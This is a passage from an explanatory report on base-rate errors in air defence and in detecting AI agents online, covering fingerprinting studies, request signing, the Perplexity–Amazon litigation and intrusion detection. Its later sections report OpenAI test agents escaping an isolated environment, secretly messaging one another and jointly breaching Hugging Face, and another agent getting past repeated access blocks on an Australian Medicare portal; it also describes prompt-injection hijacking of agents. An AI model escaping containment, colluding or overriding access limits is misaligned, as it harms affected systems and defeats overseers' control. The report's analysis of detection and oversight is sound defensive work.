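On these figures, a crew that gave strangers' lives the same weight as its own would have fired only if it was nearly convinced of an attack before it examined the aircraft. If the operator near Tehran overlooked the climb, he is an exception, because much of his apparent evidence then came from the misaligned display. The inputs are guesses, and a crew that feared for its own life would have fired at a lower probability of attack. Even so, expectation probably persuaded the crews of the Vincennes and the Buk more than anything on the screen did.

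That does not prove that expectation caused the shootdowns, because these cases were chosen for having ended in one. Many crews have expected attacks and never fired at an airliner. Reducing expectation is also dangerous, as the attack on the Stark showed.

### Did crowded skies cause the errors?

People who blame crowding for these shootdowns may mean that crews had too many aircraft to follow, or that civil and military aircraft used the same areas, so an aircraft's position revealed little about which kind it was. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

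Flight 655 took off from an airfield that fighters also used. Its normal route took it almost straight toward the crew that shot it down, as did Flight 752's. Over Ukraine, military transports could fly at the same altitude as airliners. If civil and military aircraft had kept to separate places, crews could have identified them by position alone.

More traffic also gives crews more chances to make a mistake, as it did for the Patriot batteries in 2003. This would be true even if a crew only had to watch one aircraft at a time.

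There is less evidence that crews had too many tracks to follow. Over Ukraine and at Tehran, the airliners were typically minutes apart. The Vincennes is a partial exception because its crew may have confused Flight 655 with another aircraft, though that mistake can happen with only two aircraft present.

One way to test the claim is to imagine each case with no other airliners in the sky. The Buk crew would still have seen an unidentified aircraft labelled as a foe, and the Tor operator would still have seen a target that appeared to come from the direction of Iraq. Neither would have had a better reason to hold fire. The answer is less clear for the Vincennes, but the gun battle, the warning and the airliner's course would have been the same.

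David Carlson, commander of the frigate Sides, observed the same aircraft in the same traffic as the Vincennes and judged it to be an airliner. Crowding therefore cannot explain why the two ships disagreed. Carlson was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not approaching his ship, so he had less reason for fear and more attention to spare. He reported his judgement after the shootdown, which is a reason for some caution.

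The number of airliners that passed safely is a weaker argument than it seems. It carries some weight in the Gulf, where traffic at the July 1988 rate would amount to about 92,000 flights a year. In Ukraine, most of the 160 airliners that crossed on the day Flight 17 was shot down did so while the launcher was elsewhere. If the witnesses are right that the launcher fired within minutes of arriving, Flight 17 may have been one of the first airliners the launcher's crew saw. The operator near Tehran may have been watching his radar for only seven minutes.

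Heavy civil traffic should make an informed crew more cautious, because any one aircraft is less likely to be an attacker. These crews either did not know how much there was or gave it too little weight. Crowding made the airliners harder to recognise and put more of them at risk, but the decision to fire depended more on fear of an attack and on missing or misread information.

### Mistakes in an empty sky

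If crowding were the main cause, weapons should make few such mistakes over the open sea. The automatic Phalanx gun is a test of this, because its designers expected ships to use it there. It has no IFF. Its computer uses radar measurements of how an object moves to classify it as a threat to the ship or not.

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising with its Phalanx gun in the Pacific, about 2,400 kilometres west of Hawaii, when it hit the American A-6 attack aircraft towing the target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's range. The officer's mistake was part of the cause, but the gun also could not identify the A-6 as friendly.

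Similar accidents had already happened on American ships. In October 1989, during an exercise off the US east coast, the Phalanx on the USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri but injured no one.

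In the El Paso accident, the gun hit its intended target, so better identification of aircraft would not have saved the officer. The other two cases were failures to tell threats from legitimate traffic. Neither happened in heavy traffic, and the Gettysburg's shootdown of a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in 2024 did not either.

These accidents happened because the base rate of threats can be low even when the sky is nearly empty. Precision depends on the ratio of threats to legitimate objects, not on the total number of objects. During an exercise there are no real missiles, so the base rate is zero and every aircraft the gun classifies as a threat is a false positive. Such an error can kill someone even if only one friendly aircraft is within range.

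Empty skies reduce the number of people at risk. No Phalanx accident has killed nearly as many people as an airliner shootdown, partly because airliners seldom come within the gun's range of a kilometre or two. A crew can also keep the gun from firing until friendly aircraft have left, though this precaution failed in 1996. It protects aircraft by keeping them away from the weapon, not by identifying them more accurately.

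### Closing the airspace

A government can apply the same precaution to a whole region by closing its airspace. Civil aircraft stay away, so a crew's mistakes no longer endanger them.

Closing airspace also makes alarms more reliable. With 10 attackers among 10,000 airliners, only 9% of the alarms from the 99% test described earlier would be correct. Keeping out all but 10 of the airliners would raise that to 99%.

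Each legitimate aircraft still flying would be in more danger, however. An air-defence crew that believes the airspace is closed has good reason to treat any aircraft there as hostile, including an airliner whose pilots did not receive the warning, an ambulance helicopter or a friendly fighter with a broken transponder. A closure therefore works best when authorities also tell air-defence crews about every exception.

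An airspace closure must also cover everything the weapons can reach, and take effect before anyone fires. Ukraine's closure in 2014 stopped just below the height of Flight 17. In Russia, "Carpet" is the code for clearing civil aircraft from an area. According to Trend, about eight minutes after the pilots of Flight 8243 lost their main controls, a liaison officer told Grozny that Carpet was in force. Even a prompt order takes time to work, because aircraft already in the air have to land or fly out of range.

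Closing airspace costs money because airlines must cancel flights or use more fuel on longer routes, and the country loses the fees they pay to cross it. As a rough illustration, if 160 airliners a day each made a 20-minute detour at $100 a minute, the detours would cost $320,000 a day. If each life is valued at $5 million, the loss of the 298 people on Flight 17 comes to about $1.5 billion. On these assumptions, a closure is worth its cost if the daily chance of such a shootdown would otherwise be greater than about one in 4,700. The risk over eastern Ukraine could easily have been that high after missiles hit two military aircraft above 6,000 metres in three days.

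Closing airspace is even easier to justify when the danger will be brief. Closing Tehran's main airport from midnight on 8 January 2020 would have delayed or diverted the 30 flights before Flight 752 and some that followed. Closing a country's airspace for a war that lasts years is far more expensive. A closure also signals to an enemy that the country expects an attack, which may be why governments hesitate even when the financial cost is small.

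Airports can also close for threats that do not exist. Duma's *Девет месеца по-късно* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Copenhagen Airport cancelled flights on 22 September 2025 after people reported flying objects that they thought were drones. After nine months of investigation, the police could neither confirm nor rule out that foreign drones had flown over the airport, according to Poulsen's *Dronerne over Københavns Lufthavn* (2026). If a few sightings are enough to close an airport, somebody with a cheap drone can close one deliberately and repeatedly.

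That weakness is a good reason to demand better evidence before a long closure, but much less of a reason to avoid a short one. A closure is a reversible response, meaning a defensive action that can be undone if it proves mistaken. Copenhagen's passengers were delayed by hours or days, so a government can reasonably close an airport on evidence far too weak to justify firing a missile.

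## Identifying AI agents on the web, 2025 and 2026

A government can clear its airspace of airliners while it looks for attackers, but an online shop has to recognise harmful visitors while legitimate ones are using the site. For about thirty years, most websites did this with a simple rule that people were welcome and automated programs, known as bots, mostly were not. The main exceptions were useful bots, such as the crawlers that index pages for search engines.

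*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) explains why the rule worked. A site could assume that a human visitor was one person who read at human speed, for personal use, and was accountable for their actions. A visitor who passed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people solve more easily than programs, was therefore unlikely to copy the whole catalogue or try thousands of stolen passwords.

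A rule that sorts visitors into bots and customers fails for AI agents, because an agent can be both. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person or organisation with little supervision. If a user asks for the cheapest return flight to New York, the agent can open a browser, compare fares, fill in the airline's form and pay. Blocking every bot would turn this customer away, but admitting anything that resembles a customer may also let in software that tests stolen credit cards.

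In *The age of agents*, written for Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites and sells them protection against bots, Lee contrasts agents with crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot. GPTBot does one repetitive job for one company, so a site that knows the company also knows roughly what the crawler will do. An agent takes orders from individual users, so knowing which company built it tells a site much less. One user may want to book a flight, while another may want to buy up every ticket to a concert.

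### How much traffic comes from agents

The published figures mostly count AI bots of all kinds, and they come from companies that sell protection against bots. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) collects several of them. The security company Imperva put bots at 51% of web traffic in 2024, and Cloudflare put AI bots at 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025. Both companies benefit if website owners believe that bots are widespread, although they also see far more traffic than any university could.

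Neither number measures how much traffic comes from agents that act for users. AI bots include crawlers that collect text to train models, which would make 8.7% too high an estimate for agents. But an agent that uses an ordinary browser may be mistaken for a person and not be counted. Agents have spread since 2025, so their share is probably higher in late 2026.

Such figures can change meaning as people repeat them. Wang and colleagues describe Cloudflare's 38.7% figure for 2024 first as the share of the million most popular websites that received AI bot traffic, and later as AI bots' share of all web traffic. The first is much more plausible, because Cloudflare put AI bots' share of page requests at 8.7% a year later.

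### Names and addresses

The weakest form of identification is the name a visitor gives itself. Every browser request includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software that sent it. A site can also publish a file called robots.txt that lists which bots may read each part of the site. Both depend on the visitor's honesty, and a scraper can put the name of a welcome crawler in its user-agent string, or claim to be Chrome, much as a hostile pilot can transmit a civil transponder code.

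*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found widespread violations of robots.txt by AI bots, and a finding that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively block such bots. Many agents run on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, so they send the same user-agent string as millions of people without having to falsify it.

Network addresses are harder to fake. An operator can publish the addresses its bots use, and a site can check each request against the list. An impostor could put a false address on a request, but the site would send its answer to that address, so the impostor would never receive it.

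Identifying an agent by its IP address works well for a crawler in a company's data centre, but not for an agent in a browser on the user's laptop, because its requests come from the same home connection as the user's own. If an agent runs on a rented cloud service, the address identifies the service, which may have thousands of other customers.

### Fingerprints

A site can also identify visitors by how their software behaves rather than by what they claim to be. Two American research groups tested this method, called fingerprinting, on AI agents in 2026.

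Wang and colleagues built an imitation website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. They ran seven agents on it, 1,000 times each. The agents included OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. They also recruited 56 students, who produced 546 records. For each visit, the site recorded 418 features of the browser, such as screen resolution, and 50 features of the visitor's behaviour. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

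The browser features were of limited use because several agents shared the same browser. The agents' behaviour distinguished them from people and from one another. Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, some repeatedly deleted and retyped their words, and some clicked buttons without first moving the mouse towards them.

The classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. This comparison favors the classifier, which was trained on hundreds of visits by each agent to the same pages. Cloudflare's product has to work on unfamiliar sites and agents, and its customers would object if it often mistook people for bots.

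Kang and colleagues tested six agents: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the computer-using agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent visited seven test pages 30 times. Thirty people did the same, and three traditional crawlers made 30 visits each. The site recorded four kinds of evidence, including TLS settings, which are the encryption methods a browser offers when it opens a secure connection, and HTTP headers, which are the lines of information sent with each request.

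| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| TLS settings | 76.7% |
| HTTP headers | 82.0% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |
| All four together | 100% |

The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost identical TLS settings and headers. The classifier never correctly identified Google's agent from TLS settings alone or headers alone. Mouse movements and keystrokes distinguished all three. Browser Use was easier to recognise, because 89% of its requests had combinations of headers that a real browser would not send.

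### Why 100% in a test is not 100% on a website

A perfect score on 30 people is weak evidence about millions of visitors. If the classifier wrongly flagged one person in every 100, the probability that it would still judge 30 people correctly is:

0.99^30 = 74%

Suppose such a classifier screens 100,000 visits to a site, 1,000 of them from agents, and catches every agent. It would also flag 990 of the 99,000 human visits, so about half of its alarms would be wrong. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 9.5% would still flag nobody in a test on 30 people about one time in 20. On this site, fewer than 10% of its alarms would be correct.

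These calculations concern only whether a visitor is an agent. If one agent in 100 were malicious, 10 of the first classifier's 1,990 alarms, or about 0.5%, would be for malicious agents.

The test site also gave the classifier some help that a real site would not. All 30 people used a laptop belonging to the researchers. This protected their privacy, but it gave the human visits a common set of TLS settings and headers. Kang and colleagues checked for this by removing the features that could reveal a particular machine. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines precision with the hit rate:

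F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

Without those features, the score for recognising people by their TLS settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A classifier using behaviour alone still scored 1, so the laptop cannot fully explain the results.

The behavioural classifier, however, may have benefited from a clue that would not help in a shop, where customers open whatever pages they like. Its inputs included which pages each visitor had opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last test page in all 30 of their runs.

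Another difficulty is that a site may have to decide before a visitor has done much. After three requests, the average F1 score was only a little above 0.6. Kang and colleagues suggest making visitors pass through a harmless page first, so the site can watch them before it shows anything valuable.

They did not test the classifier against an adversary trying to fool it, or against new versions of the agents. They argued that imitation would take a lot of effort, especially for TLS settings. But the earlier work they describe includes a public software library that can imitate other programs' TLS settings, and an attacker can also use a real browser. Human movements are harder to imitate convincingly, but Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. Ordinary product improvements could cause this without any intent to deceive.

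An attacker could also avoid detection by looking like an agent that the site accepts. Browser Use and Skyvern are open source, so anyone can run them and leave a genuine fingerprint, which identifies the software but not the person using it.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026), a third and smaller study, recorded 720 visits by 12 people, six bot configurations and three agent configurations. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks that were not in their training data. This suggests that some behavioural differences carry over from one task to another, although 12 people can't represent everyone who uses the web.

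### How an agent signs its requests

Cryptographic signatures identify an agent's operator much more reliably. Cloudflare announced a method called Web Bot Auth in May 2025, which uses an existing standard for signing web requests. It has four steps:

1. The operator creates a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, which anyone can check with the matching public key.
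2. The operator publishes the public key at a standard location on its own website, and may register it with a service such as Cloudflare.
3. When the agent visits a site, its software computes a signature from the private key, the name of that site and an expiry time. It sends the signature with the request and indicates where to find the public key.
4. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, obtains the public key and checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired.

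An impostor can copy the operator's name but can't make a valid signature without the operator's private key. A signature copied from an earlier request will fail on any other site, because it covers the original site's name. It can be reused on the original site only until it expires, which happens soon.

A few months later Cloudflare introduced a category called signed agents. According to Lee, an agent qualifies if end users generally direct it, its requests carry valid Web Bot Auth signatures, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

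Membership does not guarantee access to a website. Cloudflare's own remote browser signs its requests, but Cloudflare still gives it a bot score of 1, which marks it as automated. Lee says website owners can now write separate rules for agents they recognise, which they might previously have blocked along with everything else.

The company that provides the browser usually signs the requests, so a valid signature from Browserbase shows that a request came through Browserbase, but not which customer ordered it. When an agent runs on users' own computers, each copy of the program would need its own private key or would have to get signatures from a server, because somebody would extract a key that every copy shared.

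Signing is also voluntary, which limits what a site can infer from a missing signature. Suppose malicious agents never sign. If 20% of legitimate agents do, a missing signature multiplies the odds that an agent is malicious by only 1.25 (1 / 0.8). If 95% of legitimate agents sign, it multiplies the odds by 20. Wider use would therefore make unsigned agents more suspicious, including harmless ones whose developers had not adopted the system. Airliners can look suspicious for the same reason to a crew that relies on encrypted IFF, because they cannot answer it.

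### Agents that pay

Card companies have built related schemes for agents that buy things. In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which is based on Web Bot Auth. A Visa-approved agent signs its requests to a shop and indicates whether it is browsing or ready to pay. The shop can check the signature before it accepts the order.

Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It replaces the customer's card number with a token, a substitute number that the customer authorises a particular agent to use. A stolen token is worth much less than a stolen card number because it works only within the limits attached to it.

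These schemes give a shop evidence that a cardholder has authorised the agent to pay, which Web Bot Auth alone does not provide. The customer can also dispute a mistaken purchase afterwards. But many visits end without a payment, and a shop learns little from a card scheme about an agent that only reads prices or collects account data.

### What a signature leaves open

E-mail has already been through a similar change. Since 2007, the DKIM standard has let the owner of an internet domain sign outgoing messages and publish the public key. A later system, DMARC, lets the owner ask others to reject messages that fail the check. Together they made it much harder to forge mail from a bank's address. Spam continued because spammers could register their own domains and sign their messages correctly.

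Signatures still helped to filter spam, since a mail service could record how each domain behaved and reject mail from the worst. This works less well for a large free provider, whose signature is equally valid on a message from a friend and one from a fraudster. An agent platform with many customers has the same problem. A site that blocked the whole platform over one bad customer would also lose the good ones.

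A signature also can't show whether an agent is still doing what its user wanted. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or message, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Wang and colleagues note that malicious websites can use this to extract a user's private information. A signed agent taken over in this way will keep sending valid signatures, because its software and key haven't changed.

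Amazon raised this kind of danger when it sued Perplexity over Comet in November 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* says Amazon cited one press report that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant to steal data, and another that Comet would open the website in an obvious phishing email and ask its user for bank login details. Identifying Comet would not have prevented either problem, but it would have let a shop work out which accounts to examine once the weakness became known.

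Another gap, according to Xu and Li, is that a signature doesn't show whether an AI model is involved, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated identity too. They propose a reversed CAPTCHA that is easy for a language model and hard for a simple program. The site generates a long written report and asks a question about it whose answer it already has. Eight models answered with 96.5% accuracy overall, and the test used an average of 1,647 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). This would make mass abuse by cheap scripts more expensive, but it would not keep out an attacker who can pay for a model.

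### Perplexity and Cloudflare

Even perfect identification would not settle whether an agent is legitimate when its user wants it on a site and the site's owner does not. Two disputes about this have centred on Perplexity.

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading websites' instructions to stay out. Kang and colleagues summarise the charge as impersonating legitimate users by faking the user-agent string. Perplexity answered that its software was an assistant, not a crawler, because it fetched a page only in response to a user's question. It added that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed Browserbase's traffic to it.

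Technical evidence cannot settle Perplexity's first argument, which is about permission. The second argument is factual, and signed requests would have helped to resolve it by showing which traffic came from Browserbase, though not whether Perplexity had ordered that traffic.

### Perplexity and Amazon

The dispute with Amazon went to court. Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The assistant can also log in to the user's account and place orders.

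Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that such products were not welcome in its shop. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Comet was deliberately evading identification and putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

Perplexity replied in a blog post called "Bullying is not innovation". According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon wins preliminary injunction*, its main argument was that users had granted Comet access to their own accounts, so Comet had the same permissions as they did. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, which an agent doesn't see. Amazon had a further commercial interest because it had launched its own AI agents in 2025.

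Older case law favoured Amazon. The law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that logged in to Facebook on its users' behalf. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California, held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though the users had willingly shared their passwords.

In March 2026 a district judge in California applied similar reasoning and temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". At the hearing, she had indicated that the decision was close.

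The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* called this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the user "accesses" Amazon's computers and the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The federal anti-hacking law applies to people and companies that access a computer without authorisation, so Amazon was unlikely to win under it.

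Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. The judges also thought the evidence of harm was weak. Only one of the security risks described by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. But the ruling left open whether, if the facts were different, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's computers itself, and whether the company could be liable under other laws.

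Smith identified Perplexity's refusal to announce its Comet assistant in the user-agent string as the core of the dispute. Amazon has a stronger case for asking Perplexity to identify Comet than for keeping it out. If agents were identified, Amazon could investigate a hijacked one or limit how fast one works, and customers could still use the assistant they preferred. But unlike an airliner, which is safer when it identifies itself, an agent that does so may be shut out. Amazon could use the identification to block Comet, so Perplexity had a good reason not to provide it.

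Bandara and colleagues propose a compromise in which agents identify themselves and have the same access rights as the people they represent. Sites would limit the rate of agents' requests instead of blocking them. This would remove much of the incentive to hide, but it would also require shops to serve software that skips their advertisements and recommendations. Amazon has shown no sign of accepting that.

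Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider its ruling. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges.

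Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that a federal judge in California had cut parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The decision does not establish that Perplexity broke the law.

Amazon has begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant cannot see passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

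Muse's users now see a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions that Amazon's customers have accepted. The August ruling left Amazon free to set such conditions. But they are a contract with the customer, so Amazon may end up enforcing them against customers it wants to keep.

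## Automatic blocking when most agents are legitimate

Amazon blocks Muse because of the company that runs it. Blocking only hostile agents is harder, because a website must find a few attackers among many customers. Intrusion detection systems, which search computer networks for signs of an attack, have had this problem for decades.

### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that the false-positive rate limits an intrusion detection system far more than its hit rate does. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, appeared in 2000.

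His example was a small office network with a couple of dozen users, whose computers log about a million records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are hostile.

Suppose a system records two intrusions and about 100,000 harmless events a day. If a detector catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. The hit rate matters much less. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions but wrongly flags just one in 100,000 harmless events, about 58% of its alarms are still real.

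Axelsson wanted at least half the alarms to be correct because a person had to read them. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, factories and ships suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more harmless activity and attacks were unlikely to grow as quickly. AI agents could increase both harmless activity and attacks, since people can use the same software to shop or to attack.

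### Ten million sessions a day

Suppose that a large platform receives 10 million agent sessions a day and that 100 of them are hostile. Its detector has a 99% hit rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It catches 99 hostile sessions and wrongly flags about 10,000 legitimate ones, so its precision is about 1%. The next table keeps the hit rate at 99% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
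|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 91% |

For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 legitimate sessions. At the original false-alarm rate, the platform would need about 105 analysts working eight-hour shifts if each alarm took five minutes to check.

Safer agents would make each alarm less reliable. If developers prevented 99 of the 100 hostile sessions, the platform would be safer, but the detector would still flag 10,000 legitimate sessions. Its precision would fall to about 0.01%, so almost every session the platform blocked would be harmless.

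Axelsson wanted half of all alarms to be real because analysts stop trusting alarms that are usually false. That reason doesn't apply when a program blocks agents automatically, without an analyst. A false positive then harms the customer whose agent is turned away, and the site can weigh that harm against the harm from an intrusion, much as a crew weighs the risk of shooting down an airliner against the risk of letting an attacker through.

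If each wrongful block costs $20 in lost sales and wasted time, the platform's 10,000 mistakes cost $200,000 a day. Blocking pays if each of the 99 intrusions it stops would have cost more than about $2,020. A theft of customer records would easily cost more than that, but a copied price list probably would not. A site may block too readily because customers and the developers of their agents bear part of the cost of wrongful blocks.

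### How often detectors are wrong

Axelsson compared his target with published tests from the 1990s and found that several systems raised between ten and 1,000 times too many false alarms. In his office network, between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been correct. Systems that flagged unusual behaviour did worst, while the best of those that searched for known attack patterns came close to the target.

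The most ambitious of these tests, run for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used simulated traffic. Hit rates fell sharply when the testers introduced unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic. Failing to vary harmless traffic would be a serious weakness in a test of agent detection, because new kinds of harmless traffic appear whenever a developer releases or updates an agent.

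These results are more than 25 years old and count alarms, not blocked customers, so they are better evidence for the arithmetic than for any estimate of how often a current product blocks a legitimate agent. Erbacher (2022) returned to Axelsson's argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and called for researchers to analyse false positives as deeply as correct detections.

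Wrongful blocks are hard to count because once a session is blocked, nobody can see what it would have done. Banks have the same problem when they decline a genuine card payment, because the customer may use another card and never complain. A site could estimate how often it blocks legitimate sessions by letting a random sample of flagged sessions continue under close observation. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten hostile sessions, so this would carry some risk.

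### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, agents escaped from this environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

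*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for the research organisation METR. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes an autonomous system that ran code on the company's servers, took credentials and spread through several internal clusters of machines. The company had logged more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which AI model was responsible and named no operator.

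Hugging Face would have blamed bystanders if it had judged the agents by their accounts and network address. The agents had used credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online. They had also worked from a machine belonging to another company's customer, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

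It used a language model to sort the many signals from its security systems, and found the intrusion through the correlation between several of them. This partly answers Axelsson, whose calculation treats each event separately, because an attacker who takes thousands of actions gives a detector as many chances to notice the attack.

Suppose each of the 10 million sessions in the earlier example has 100 actions, and a detector flags 5% of hostile actions and 0.1% of legitimate ones. If the site blocks only sessions with at least four flags, and the flags are independent, it stops about 74 of the 100 hostile sessions. It also blocks about 36 legitimate ones, for a precision of 67%. In practice the flags would not be fully independent, because a harmless agent with a fault may repeat the same odd action many times.

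Waiting for more flags also gives an attacker time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. How long a site can safely wait depends on how fast the attacker works. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several clusters in less than 13 hours. The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests its people had responded too slowly.

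### A filter that stopped the defenders

Hugging Face encountered a false positive during its investigation. Its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, which were full of real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face did not report how much time it lost to the refusals, and one case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but the mistake came when a delay could have done serious harm.

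The filters had not stopped the attack, because OpenAI had run its test without them. Better identification would have helped the investigators, since a provider can check in advance that a customer has a security team and let it submit such material.

### Alarms inside OpenAI

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents two weeks before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning in OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to the same type of cybersecurity test and found that agents were using an internal service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

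This alarm was correct, and the staff knew the operator because it was their own company. Knowing the source may have reassured them, because the test asked agents to break into software, so behaviour that resembled an attack could look like the test going to plan.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked the internal service offline, OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. It removed their access and fixed the flaws it knew about, but resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That is fair, although the 27 June alarm is easier to recognise in hindsight than it was among the other activity in a large research network.

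OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact before either understood what had happened. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an alert about other activity led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

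Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server. That alone would not have shown who was responsible, because an outside attacker could have broken into OpenAI and used its machines. The companies had to compare evidence to see that they were investigating the same incident.

The delay probably did little further harm to Hugging Face, where the logged attack ended on 13 July. But OpenAI's tests continued, and on 19 July agents were still breaking further into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could have stopped them almost a week earlier if Hugging Face had warned it immediately.

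### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent turned to the portal after failing to obtain non-public data from an Australian institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament.

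The agent copied public and non-public information and created a small test file on the server. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly got past repeated access blocks, but there was no evidence it had reached anyone's personal Medicare information. The research task was harmless, and a request for health statistics would have looked ordinary. The agent's continued attempts after the site had refused it were better evidence of a threat.

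Services Australia began its investigation only after OpenAI wrote to it. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September. The email went to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
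|---|---|---|
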